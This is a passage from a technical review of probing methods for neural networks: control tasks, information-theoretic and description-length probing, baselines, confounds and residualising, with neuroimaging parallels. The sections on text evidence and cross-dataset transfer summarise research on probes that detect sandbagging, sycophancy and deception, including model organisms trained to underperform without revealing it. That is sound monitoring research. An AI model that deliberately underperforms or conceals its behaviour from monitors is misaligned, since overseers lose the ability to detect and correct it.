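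*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual questions. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the shuffled control's by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An analyst with templated sentences could adapt the first control by giving each template, or each name that fills it, a random label.

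Control tasks have also prevented false positives. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether an MLP probe could read the answer to an object-colour task from the residual stream. A prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's ten top-ranked candidates. The data had only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by learning which words were colours. On one Llama model, the real probe scored 0.824 and the control probe 0.882. Without the control, the probe would have appeared to succeed on all six models in the study.

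### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang described control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running a control task on a trained copy of GPT-2, a small language model, and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both.

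| Method | Trained: real / control | Random: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% / 48.8% | 38.8% / 35.8% |
| MLP probe | 94.0% / 69.6% | 47.9% / 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% / 74.5% | 13.1% / 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell for every method. In the prompting method, Li and colleagues trained a set of vectors to place before the text so that the frozen model would output the tag itself. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network, 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns a great deal by itself. But in the other test, on the random network, it did barely better than always giving the most common tag, which suggests the opposite.

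A probe can memorize a tag for "dog" only if it can recognize "dog" from the activations. Control accuracy therefore measures how well a particular probe can identify words in a particular representation and attach arbitrary labels to them. Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same activations. If two probes are equally accurate on the real task, the analyst should prefer the one with much lower control accuracy, because it is less able to make up for what the network lacks.

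Comparisons between layers or networks are harder to interpret. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0, only because control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can rely on it more. This is a plausible reason to doubt that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but it does not show that the second layer does, because a layer that merely blurred word identities would also raise selectivity.

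A probe can be selective without finding the labelled property itself. One that relied on sentence length instead would also do badly on random labels, and so would appear selective. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property is therefore too strong if it means that the probe has found that property. Selectivity also depends on the probe, so low selectivity doesn't show that the property is missing. The same ELMo layer had a selectivity of 26.0 with a linear probe and 4.5 with an MLP.

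### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property and learning it. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the label T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to specify it, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who knows R. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label. On average over new examples, this can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the information. For a balanced yes-or-no property, H(T) is 1 bit, so a linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits shows that the representation contains at least 0.7 bits about the property.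 If an MLP reaches 0.2 bits, the representation must contain at least 0.8. On this view, the most accurate probe is always the best one, however complex it is.

The same theory undermines the use of probes to measure what a network has achieved. No layer can add information about the input (the data-processing inequality), so a representation can't contain more information about T than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that no two words in context receive exactly the same vector. The sentence can then in principle be recovered from its representations, so those of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. A random network that keeps different inputs distinct would contain just as much.

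They proposed measuring how much information context adds instead. A control function replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, and the gain is the information in the contextual vectors minus the information in the fixed ones. For part-of-speech tags, they estimated that BERT carried more information than the control in only five of eleven languages, which suggests that knowing the word is usually enough. For grammatical relations between words, they estimated that BERT carried more in all eleven, but at most 12% more. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representation are equivalent controls for choosing a probe, so the two approaches differ more in their justification than in practice.

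One reply to the argument from information is that format matters as well as content. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" when they are equal. The activation determines the label, so it contains the full 1 bit, but logistic regression on a and b learns zero weights and extracts nothing. Adding the product ab as a third coordinate adds no information, but it lets a linear probe extract the whole bit. A later layer can make information easier to extract in this way, and mutual information does not measure that change. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

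### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so accurate and confident predictions make the message short. The receiver also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send.

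Their online code avoids sending the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a random seed and a training method. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides train a probe on these labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain:

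codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block of labels | activations)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A property that the probe can learn from a few examples has a short code, because the later blocks are cheap.

For example, 16 yes-or-no labels might be split into blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8, with the probe giving each correct label within a block the same probability. The table compares an easily extracted property with a harder one.

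| Block | Labels seen before | Easy: probability, bits | Hard: probability, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labels | 0 | 0.50, 2.00 | 0.50, 2.00 |
| 2 labels | 2 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.50, 2.00 |
| 4 labels | 4 | 0.90, 0.61 | 0.60, 2.95 |
| 8 labels | 8 | 0.95, 0.59 | 0.95, 0.59 |
| Total | | 3.84 bits | 7.54 bits |

The final probes are equally good, so comparing them would not reveal the difference. Without a model, the labels would take 16 bits, so the code compresses the labels for the easy property by a factor of 4.2 and those for the hard one by 2.1.

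Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / control | Online code, kilobits: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity was negative, but the real tags still had the shorter code. At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags needed more than five times as many bits. A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and it ranked the layers and tasks the same way. It also prunes the probe during training, and the pruned probes were much smaller for real tags than for random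 ones.

Description length still depends on both the representation and the probe. Changing the type of probe or the training method may change which properties are easy to decode. However, description length lets the analyst compare layers by a measured quantity instead of having to decide whether a probe is too powerful. The baselines that researchers use for accuracy work equally well for description length.

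### What simpler inputs rule out

Probing something simpler than the trained network helps locate the source of a score. The simplest choice is the raw input, such as pixel values or word counts. If a linear probe does as well on the input as on the activations, the property was already linearly readable before the network processed it. In a language model, the analyst can also probe the embedding layer, which contains only a fixed vector for each token. A higher score at a later layer rules out a lookup based on individual tokens. ELMo's layer 0 is a similar baseline. Tagging accuracy there is 93.7%, so context reduced the error from 6.3% to 2.5% at layer 1.

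An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. If a probe scores higher on the trained network, the architecture and random mixing of the inputs don't fully explain its accuracy. They largely did in Alain and Bengio's digit-recognition network. The analyst should report which weights were random, because "untrained" can describe a network with some trained weights or none. Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers that add context. A linear probe reached 96.3% on it, against 96.6% on the trained second layer. The random GPT-2 had no trained weights, and the linear probe reached 38.8%.

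*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows why one baseline may not be enough. It probes DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, for properties such as object positions. The scores below are R², the share of the variance in a property that the probe predicts. SVG-World is the paper's own set of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and the other sets show single objects.

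| Images | Raw pixels | Untrained DINOv3 | Trained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

On SVG-World, the trained network is far ahead of the untrained one, which looks like evidence that training made the positions readable. But a linear probe could read them almost perfectly from the pixels, so training mainly preserved what random layers would have scrambled. Only on MPI3D-realistic did the trained network make the properties more readable than they were in the input. (The pixel vectors were four times as long as the activation vectors, which gave the probe more weights to use.)

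Baselines also need their own probe settings. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the untrained DINOv3 scored only 0.33 on SVG-World. Its activations had far less variance than the trained network's, so the same penalty constrained the probe more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the untrained network's score to 0.66, while the trained network's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

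### Why random features support linear probes

Kutluozen and colleagues use a classical result about random features to explain why high probe accuracy may require no learning by the network. Let ψ(x; ω) be the response of a unit with random weights ω to an input x. Suppose that a property z(x) equals an average of such responses over all possible weights, each multiplied by a coefficient β(ω). Many smooth properties have this form. A random layer with d units provides a sample of d responses, and a linear probe can estimate z by averaging them with the same coefficients:

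ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ω_i) ψ(x; ω_i)

This is a sample mean, so its expected squared error shrinks as 1/d. If no response exceeds K in size and the mean square of the coefficients is at most R², the error is at most K²R²/d. For example, with K = 1, R = 5 and 1,000 random units, the bound is 0.025. A complicated property needs larger coefficients and therefore more units. The result guarantees that a good linear readout exists, but the probe still needs enough examples to find it.

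A high forward R², meaning the R² of an ordinary probe that predicts properties from activations, is therefore compatible with two very different geometries. In what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the activations are mostly a linear function of the properties:

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

with a residual ε that is uncorrelated with z and has little variance compared with Wz. In the other geometry, the properties are linearly readable from a large curved surface, most of whose variation has nothing to do with them.

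### Predicting the activations from the properties

To distinguish the two geometries, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the regression and predict the activations from the properties. The reverse R² is the share of the total activation variance that this regression explains, so it measures how prominent the properties are. Suppose two properties each have a variance of 1 along their own axes, and 1,000 unrelated axes have a variance of 0.1 each. A probe can decode both properties perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 2/(2 + 100), or about 0.02.

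Two properties can explain variation along at most two directions, so the reverse R² can't exceed the share of the activations' variance that lies along their top two principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the reverse R² as a fraction of this limit.

Their second measure, spectral concentration, tests whether the properties lie along the representation's leading directions. With r independent properties, the analyst takes the top r principal components, rescales them to equal variance and calculates the average share of their variance that a linear function of the properties explains. A value near 1 means that these components are essentially the properties or mixtures of them.

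They tested the measures in a simulation whose two properties they knew exactly. They drew points from a square, passed the coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results into a network with one hidden layer. Some networks kept their random weights. Others learned to output the original coordinates through a linear readout, either with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or without it. At a width of 1,024 units, the results were:

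| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 |

The ordinary probe could not distinguish the three networks, and its score on the random one was already close to 1 at about 100 units. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay mattered because reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights. Penalizing those weights therefore favors placing the properties along the network's leading directions. Spectral concentration was less informative in wide networks, since it reached 0.71 for random weights at 1,024 units.

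### Trained vision networks

On SVG-World, Kutluozen and colleagues compared six trained vision transformers with untrained versions of the same architectures. The properties were the 12 position coordinates of the people and animals. The reverse R² was 0.17–0.26 for the trained networks (26–38% of the ceiling) and 0.02–0.03 for the untrained ones (4–5%). Spectral concentration was also higher after training, at 0.21–0.27 compared with 0.02–0.04. The positions therefore accounted for much more of the representation in the trained networks than in the untrained ones, but none of the trained networks was close to a linear world model.

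The raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.17, which was 42% of their ceiling, so the trained networks had not made the positions much more prominent than they were in the input. Properties can also become easier to decode without accounting for more of the representation. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

SVG-World also draws every scene in two visual styles, an underwater world and a Western one, with the same layout. Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other. For the trained DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 between styles. For the untrained version, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Training DINOv3 therefore still gave an advantage when the style changed, which is difficult to explain if the probe had only found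 a readout specific to one set of images. The evidence from other networks was weaker. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, had a correlation of 0.34 between styles, compared with 0.31 for its untrained version.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the trained networks reached 28–36% of their ceiling and the untrained ones 7–11%. On dSprites, however, DINOv3 had a lower reverse R² after training (0.09) than before it (0.61). Position, size and colour account for much of the pixel variation in images of a single object on a plain background, so a random network that stays close to its input can have a high reverse R² without having learned anything.

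A low reverse R² doesn't prove that a representation is poor either, because the measure is linear. Suppose a network encodes an object's hue, an angle θ between −π and π, as a perfect circle (cos θ, sin θ). The activation determines the hue exactly, but a linear function of θ can't follow a circle, so the reverse R² is only 3/π², or about 0.30. If the analyst describes the same hue by its cosine and sine, the reverse R² becomes 1. Kutluozen and colleagues used such pairs for cyclic properties. In two of the six combinations of transformer and single-object dataset, changing the description reversed whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher.

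## Telling the labelled property from its correlates

A probe can pass every check on its data split and fitting and still respond to something other than the labelled property. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up such a case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They used Qwen3-14B to test the common claim that language models represent different modes of reasoning in different ways. They took each mode from its own dataset, as researchers who compare reasoning modes usually do, with 250 problems from each: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow from the premises), ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction (generalizing from observed patterns), and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation for two observations).

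A probe at the last token of the prompt identified the mode with 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A second probe, trained to name the dataset, also scored 100%, as it had to, because the two sets of labels divide the problems identically. One obvious difference is that αNLI problems offer two answers and the others offer four. But when Sahoo and colleagues left out αNLI, the probe still separated the other two modes almost perfectly, so the number of options wasn't its only cue. (They report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. On a balanced dataset it should reach 66.7%, by recognizing every αNLI problem and guessing between the other two classes.)

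They then residualised the activations, subtracting whatever a regression could predict from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. These are nuisance variables, measured properties that vary with the label and may account for the probe's accuracy. Response length could affect the activations even before the model began to write, since *How Much is Left?* (2026) finds that language models linearly encode the length of the output still to come. After the subtraction, the probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Sahoo and colleagues concluded that format explained the whole separation.

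They also ran a steering test on up to 15 problems that the model had answered wrongly, pushing its activations from the mean of one mode towards the mean of another while it generated an answer. The model then got 40.0% right, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. The p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well. With 15 problems, the gap of 8.3 points is little more than one problem, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

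A third analysis assigned each piece of written reasoning to the mode whose description it most resembled. The assigned mode matched the dataset's mode in 42.5% of cases, which Sahoo and colleagues interpret as a largely uniform strategy across datasets. But with several hundred problems, 42.5% is about five standard deviations above the 33.3% expected by chance. The model's reasoning therefore did differ somewhat between datasets, although a difference in topic alone could explain this.

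### When the source determines the label

The fall from 100% to 33.5% would have happened whether or not the model encodes reasoning modes. Least-squares regression on source indicators makes the residuals average zero within each source, even when the regression includes other variables, such as response length. If each source contains only one class, the residuals also average zero within each class.

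A logistic-regression probe scores at chance on such data. When the classes are balanced and share a mean, setting all the weights to zero satisfies the condition for the best fit, and because the problem is convex, no other weights fit better. With zero weights, the probe assigns every class the same probability. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly, but with 250 examples per source and a penalty of 1, at most 0.4% of the differences between class means would remain.

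For example, suppose the activation has one coordinate, which is the sum of a mode effect and a source effect. Network A encodes the mode. Deduction, induction and abduction add 0, 1 and 2 to its activation, and the three sources add 0, 10 and 20. Network B does not encode the mode, and its sources add 0, 11 and 22. The table gives the mean activation for each mode.

| Design | Network A (encodes mode) | Network B (does not) |
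|---|---|---|
| One mode per source | 0, 11, 22 | 0, 11, 22 |
| One mode per source, residualised on source | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every mode in every source | 10, 11, 12 | 11, 11, 11 |
| Every mode in every source, residualised on source | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one mode per source, the two networks look the same both before and after residualising, so neither the original 100% nor the final 33.5% is evidence of whether the model encodes reasoning modes. When every source contains all three modes in equal numbers, the networks look different, and residualising helps because it removes the large differences between sources but keeps the small differences between modes.

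Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove real signal. They leave a regression on only option count and response length for later work, but that would not answer the question either, since any accuracy that survived could come from vocabulary or topic. They also recommend benchmarks in which all three modes share the same format, number of options and vocabulary, and these could answer it. A researcher could write deductive, inductive and abductive problems in each of three formats, train the probe on two formats and test it on the third.

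In most datasets, the label is partly correlated with the source of the examples. Suppose 90% of the examples in one source are positive and 10% in another of equal size. The correlation between source and label is 0.8, so source explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the label. The other 36% lies within sources, and only that part can show whether a probe relies on the labelled property or on the source. For estimating the property's own effect, 1,000 such examples are about as informative as 360 from a dataset where source and label are unrelated. A table of labels by source, made before training a probe, shows how much the label varies within each source.

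### Text that reveals the behaviour

In probes for misbehaviour, the nuisance variable is often text that gives the answer away. This text can appear in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) or in the model's written reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tests probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out tokens that contained such evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. This filtering is already standard practice when evaluating monitors that read only a model's output.

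The researchers also trained "model organisms", models made to show a particular behaviour for study. These models never mentioned the behaviour in their outputs. On them, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. If the probe scores are roughly Gaussian, d′ for sandbagging fell from 1.7 to 0.04. The extra training may have caused some of the drop by moving the activations away from those the probes had learned, but the filtering results support the same conclusion.

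A researcher repeating the test can remove text either by skipping the telltale tokens when reading activations or by deleting them from the prompt. If the tokens are only skipped, later tokens can still carry their content, because attention moves information forward. Deleting them prevents this but may also remove the behaviour, since a model without an instruction to underperform may just answer well. Model organisms avoid this problem because their behaviour comes from training rather than from the prompt.

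### A classifier with no activations

Training a classifier on nuisance variables alone is an easy way to find out how much they could explain. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for Pythia-160M, a small language model, at 32 points in its training. The probe takes each token's vector in the model's output layer and predicts the token's category in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The baseline classifier gets only simple facts about the token, such as its frequency in a sample of text, its number of letters, whether it begins with a space, and the norm of its vector.

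Two further controls sort the tokens into bins by these facts. One replaces the real category with random tokens from the same bins, and the other shuffles the labels within each bin. Suppose 80% of the capitalized tokens and 10% of the others are in the category "places". Shuffling within bins preserves both percentages, so a probe that only detects capitals will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. An ordinary shuffle would break the link with capitals, so the same probe would appear to detect places. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 shuffles for each category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

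The probe's accuracy on the examples the nuisance classifier gets wrong is more informative than the difference between their overall accuracies. If the nuisance classifier scores 85% and the probe 88%, the property doesn't necessarily contribute 3 points, since the probe may not use the nuisance variables at all. With 1,000 test examples of a yes-or-no property, the nuisance classifier gets 150 wrong. A probe that guessed would get about 75 of these right, and one that relied on the same nuisance variables would get fewer. If the probe gets 90 right, it probably has some information that the nuisance classifier lacks, though this could come from a nuisance variable that nobody measured.

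### Matched pairs

A researcher can control many unmeasured variables at once by comparing two versions of the same text. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made copies in which the answer to one step was wrong. In the main probing comparison, the clean and corrupted versions had the same question, structure and next prompt. The probe could not score well by recognizing hard problems, because each problem appeared in both classes. Across five model set-ups, the probe's AUROC for detecting the error was above 0.98 at the best layer. It was exactly 0.5 at the embedding layer when the probe read the last token.

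The pairs still differ in the wrong number itself. Multiplying an answer by ten adds a digit, so a probe might learn to detect long numbers. Goel and colleagues noted this and ran two more tests. In one they held out whole problems, and in the other they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on a fifth. The types included answers that were off by one, in the wrong unit or ten times too large. The probe still detected errors in both tests, so a cue specific to one type of error can't explain the result. A cue common to all five types, such as a number that doesn't fit the text before it, is harder to separate from the error, and may be how the model represents the error.

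Both members of a pair, like other related examples, have to go in the same part of the data split. Otherwise the probe is trained on a text almost identical to a test text but with the opposite label, which can push accuracy below chance.

### Leaving out a whole source

If the dataset has several sources and each contains every class, the researcher can train the probe on all but one source and test it on the remaining one. This is a transfer test, which means training the probe in one condition and testing it in another. A cue that predicts the class only in the training sources won't help the probe on the held-out source.

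*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests probes that predict language learners' proficiency levels from Qwen3-4B's activations on their texts. On new texts from the training collections, the errors of a linear-regression probe stayed fairly small at all 35 layers. On a collection the probe had not seen, the errors grew rapidly from about layer 27, and the predictions spread out almost evenly over the proficiency levels. Testing only on the training collections would not have revealed this problem in the late layers.

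A probe's ranking can also reverse on a new dataset. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes trained to detect deception on role-playing examples and tested on sandbagging examples. Their AUROC ranged from 0.157 to 0.273 in five models, with standard errors below 0.02, so they usually ranked deceptive examples below honest ones. The probes evidently track a property whose relation to deception differs between the two datasets. Reversing their predictions would give a high score on the sandbagging data, but the reversed probes would fail on the role-playing data.

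A researcher with only two sources can vary the link between source and label. *When Prompts Interact* (2026) does this by sampling from its datasets. In one of them, the label is drug abuse and the source is the institution the text comes from. Suppose 90% of the training texts from one institution are positive, compared with 10% from the other, and the test set reverses these rates. The accuracy of a classifier that identifies only the institution will fall from 90% in training to 10% in testing, while one that detects only drug abuse will score the same on both sets.

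A low transfer score may mean that the probe used a cue peculiar to its training source, that the network represents the property differently in the new source, or that the probe couldn't distinguish the right direction from others correlated with it in the training examples. *How Much is Left?* describes the last case for synthetic prompts in which a single feature of the prompt determines the output length. A probe can then use any direction correlated with that feature, even one unrelated to output length in other text. A high transfer score doesn't prove that the probe detects the labelled property, because all the sources may share a nuisance variable. If true statements are shorter than false ones in every source, a probe that detects length instead of truth will still transfer well.

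### Counterbalancing and residualising

In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) studied what happens when a researcher has to correct for a confound after collecting the data. They used simulations and the example of predicting a person's gender from a structural brain scan. Men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger than women's on average, so a decoder might use only overall size when the researcher wants to know about differences in particular regions.

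Counterbalancing means choosing examples so that the nuisance variable is unrelated to the label, for instance by including men with relatively small brains and women with relatively large ones. Snoek and colleagues found that doing this by discarding data inflated accuracy, because the discarded people tended to be hard to classify. Suppose a decoder classifies 70 of 100 people correctly. If the researcher drops 20 people, 12 of whom the decoder got wrong, its accuracy rises to 62 out of 80, or 77.5%, though the decoder is no better.

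A researcher who writes the examples can balance them in advance and avoid this bias. Matching the classes' averages may still not be enough. If every text in one class has 50 words, and half the texts in the other have 10 words and half have 90, the mean lengths are the same, but a unit that responds to unusually short or long texts would still separate the classes.

Residualising had the opposite bias. When Snoek and colleagues fitted the regression to the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy was too low and sometimes significantly below chance. The regression had left less association between the data and the label than would remain by chance. Suppose the regression makes the difference between the two class means exactly zero over the whole dataset. If the held-out fifth of the data happens to show a difference of +0.4, the other four fifths must average −0.1, so a decoder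 trained on them learns the wrong sign, as can happen in small samples.

The bias disappeared when they repeated the regression in every fold. For a probe, the procedure is:

1. Using only the training examples, fit a regression that predicts each coordinate of the activations from the nuisance variables.
2. Subtract its predictions from the training activations and train the probe on the remainder.
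3. Apply the same regression, with the same coefficients, to the test examples and subtract its predictions from their activations.
4. Score the probe, then repeat all the steps for the next fold.

Snoek and colleagues conclude that regressing out the confound within each fold is the only method that controls confounds appropriately. This is a good reason to prefer it to discarding data or running one regression on the full dataset. It doesn't help when the source determines the label, because the regression still makes the class means coincide in every training set. A linear regression also doesn't remove any part of the activations that depends nonlinearly on the nuisance variable.

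Even a correctly fitted regression can remove too much. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied this with scores used to evaluate language models, where the arithmetic is the same as for activations. In one example, a reward model, which is a network that scores answers according to human preferences, had to choose between a correct and a faulty program. It chose correctly 50.7% of the time when the correct program was terse and the faulty one had comments, and 61.5% of the time when the comments were on the correct program instead. Residualising reduced this gap from 10.8 points to 3.7 and hardly changed the difference in score between correct and faulty programs.

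That worked because Weon and Kang had varied the comments independently of correctness. In datasets where they could not do this, residualising sometimes improved the scores on examples that a surface-feature classifier had got wrong, but whenever it did, agreement with the labels over the full dataset fell. They also simulated cases that passed every preliminary check but where residualising still did serious harm.

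### Confounds that do not cancel between people

A design can balance a nuisance variable across a group of participants and still leave it unbalanced within each person. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) argued in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that this matters for decoding because accuracy has no sign. *fMRI*, a Discover magazine article about their study, gives the example of people imagining apples or bananas. Some find apples harder to imagine and others find bananas harder, so a brain area that responds to effort will be more active for apples in some people and for bananas in others.

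Suppose the area is more active for apples in half the participants and more active for bananas in the other half, with a d′ of 1 between the two tasks in each case. The average difference in activity is zero, so a conventional test detects no difference. But a decoder trained separately for each person can reach 69% accuracy in everyone, so the group average is also 69%. The area then appears to encode the kind of fruit, though it responds only to effort.

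Todd and colleagues found this pattern in fMRI data from people following different rules for responding to stimuli. Standard decoding seemed to reveal representations of the rules in the prefrontal cortex, but the conventional analysis did not. The average reaction time did not differ between rules, but individual people were faster with one rule or the other. When they controlled for reaction time, the decoding results disappeared. They suggested that some published findings about rule representations might have the same explanation. Their objection applies to the claim that an area represents the rule, but not to the claim that its activity predicts the rule.

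Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied with their own data on rules. They removed the effect of reaction time in two ways, and both made a negligible difference to decoding. They agreed that decoding's greater sensitivity makes it less specific and that researchers need to think carefully about what differs between conditions, but they did not accept this as a reason to go back to less sensitive methods.

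The two results are compatible, since reaction time may have differed more between rules for Todd and colleagues' participants than for Woolgar and colleagues'. In several later studies, reaction time had little effect on the results. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, people responded more slowly when judging themselves than when judging someone else. A decoder distinguished the two kinds of judgement with 63.14% accuracy in the medial prefrontal cortex, but it distinguished slow blocks of trials from fast ones with only 51.71% accuracy, not significantly above chance. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* added reaction time to its model of the differences between activity patterns, and its main findings stayed the same. In *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with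 metacognition*, the effects of reward and difficulty also remained after a correction for reaction time.

Controlling for reaction time can remove part of what the researcher is looking for, because reaction time may be a result of the representation. For example, a person may be slow with one rule because the brain represents it weakly. Controlling for response length in Sahoo and colleagues' study carries the same risk, since a deductive problem may need a longer answer because it requires deduction.

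A similar problem can arise when a researcher trains a separate probe for each of several models or templates and averages the accuracies. Text length may be balanced over all the templates together but still correlate with the label within each one, positively in some and negatively in others. Each probe can then use length to predict the label, and the average accuracy will be high. To prevent this, the researcher has to balance length within each template, or train one probe on all the templates and test it on new ones.

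### The edge of the stimulus

Kamitani and Tong's decoding of stripe orientation has a confound in the image itself. The contrast changes at the edge of the window that contains the stripes, which adds energy to the image where the stripes point towards the centre. With a circular window, vertical stripes therefore produce more energy at the top and bottom of the rim, and horizontal stripes produce more at the left and right. A voxel that covers the top of the rim may respond more to vertical stripes even if its neurons have no preferred orientation. A decoder could then identify the orientation from where the response is strongest.

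*Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* calls this effect stimulus vignetting. The study made predictions with a model of V1, tested them with fMRI, and found that the effect also occurs with many stimuli that lack a sharp edge. De Lange and Ekman thought the correlation between the predicted and measured orientation preferences was modest and left room for other sources of information. *Edge-Related Activity Is Not Necessary to Explain Orientation Decoding* (2017) had already concluded that decoding probably doesn't depend on activity near the edge.

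In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) looked for orientation tuning that vignetting could not explain. They used recordings from eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. Two models predicted each voxel's response from the output of filters applied to the photographs. The constrained model had 8 parameters and gave all orientations equal weight, so any orientation preference it showed had to come from vignetting. The full model had 57 parameters and could weight orientations differently.

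The full model's advantage over the constrained model was larger in voxels with clearer signals, where it could estimate orientation tuning reliably. On photographs held out of the fitting, the full model explained an average of 3.11% of the variance and the constrained model 3.10%, and the median was slightly higher for the constrained model. These similar scores don't rule out orientation tuning, because the full model has 57 parameters and can easily overfit a noisy voxel.

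Roth and colleagues then subtracted the constrained model's predictions from the recordings and fitted the full model to the remainder. The resulting map of preferred orientations was nearly identical to the original. As a control, they also fitted the full model to the constrained model's predictions, which produced a random map. This shows that their method doesn't by itself turn vignetting into an orientation map.

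Subtracting the confound was informative here because the photographs contain many combinations of orientation and local image energy. In Kamitani and Tong's experiment, by contrast, the grating's orientation determined the energy at its edge, much as the dataset determined the reasoning mode in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment.

The preferred orientation changed smoothly across V1 and was roughly radial, most closely at 2 to 4 degrees from the centre of gaze. Roth and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that each voxel's preference comes from an uneven sample of fine columns, and say that their findings settle the debate. The findings establish that V1 has coarse orientation tuning that vignetting doesn't explain. However, the neighbouring voxels with opposite preferences that Alink and colleagues found are still hard to reconcile with a purely smooth map. We also can't tell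 from the photographs how much of the accuracy in earlier grating experiments came from the edge of the window.

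## How activation scale changes probe accuracy

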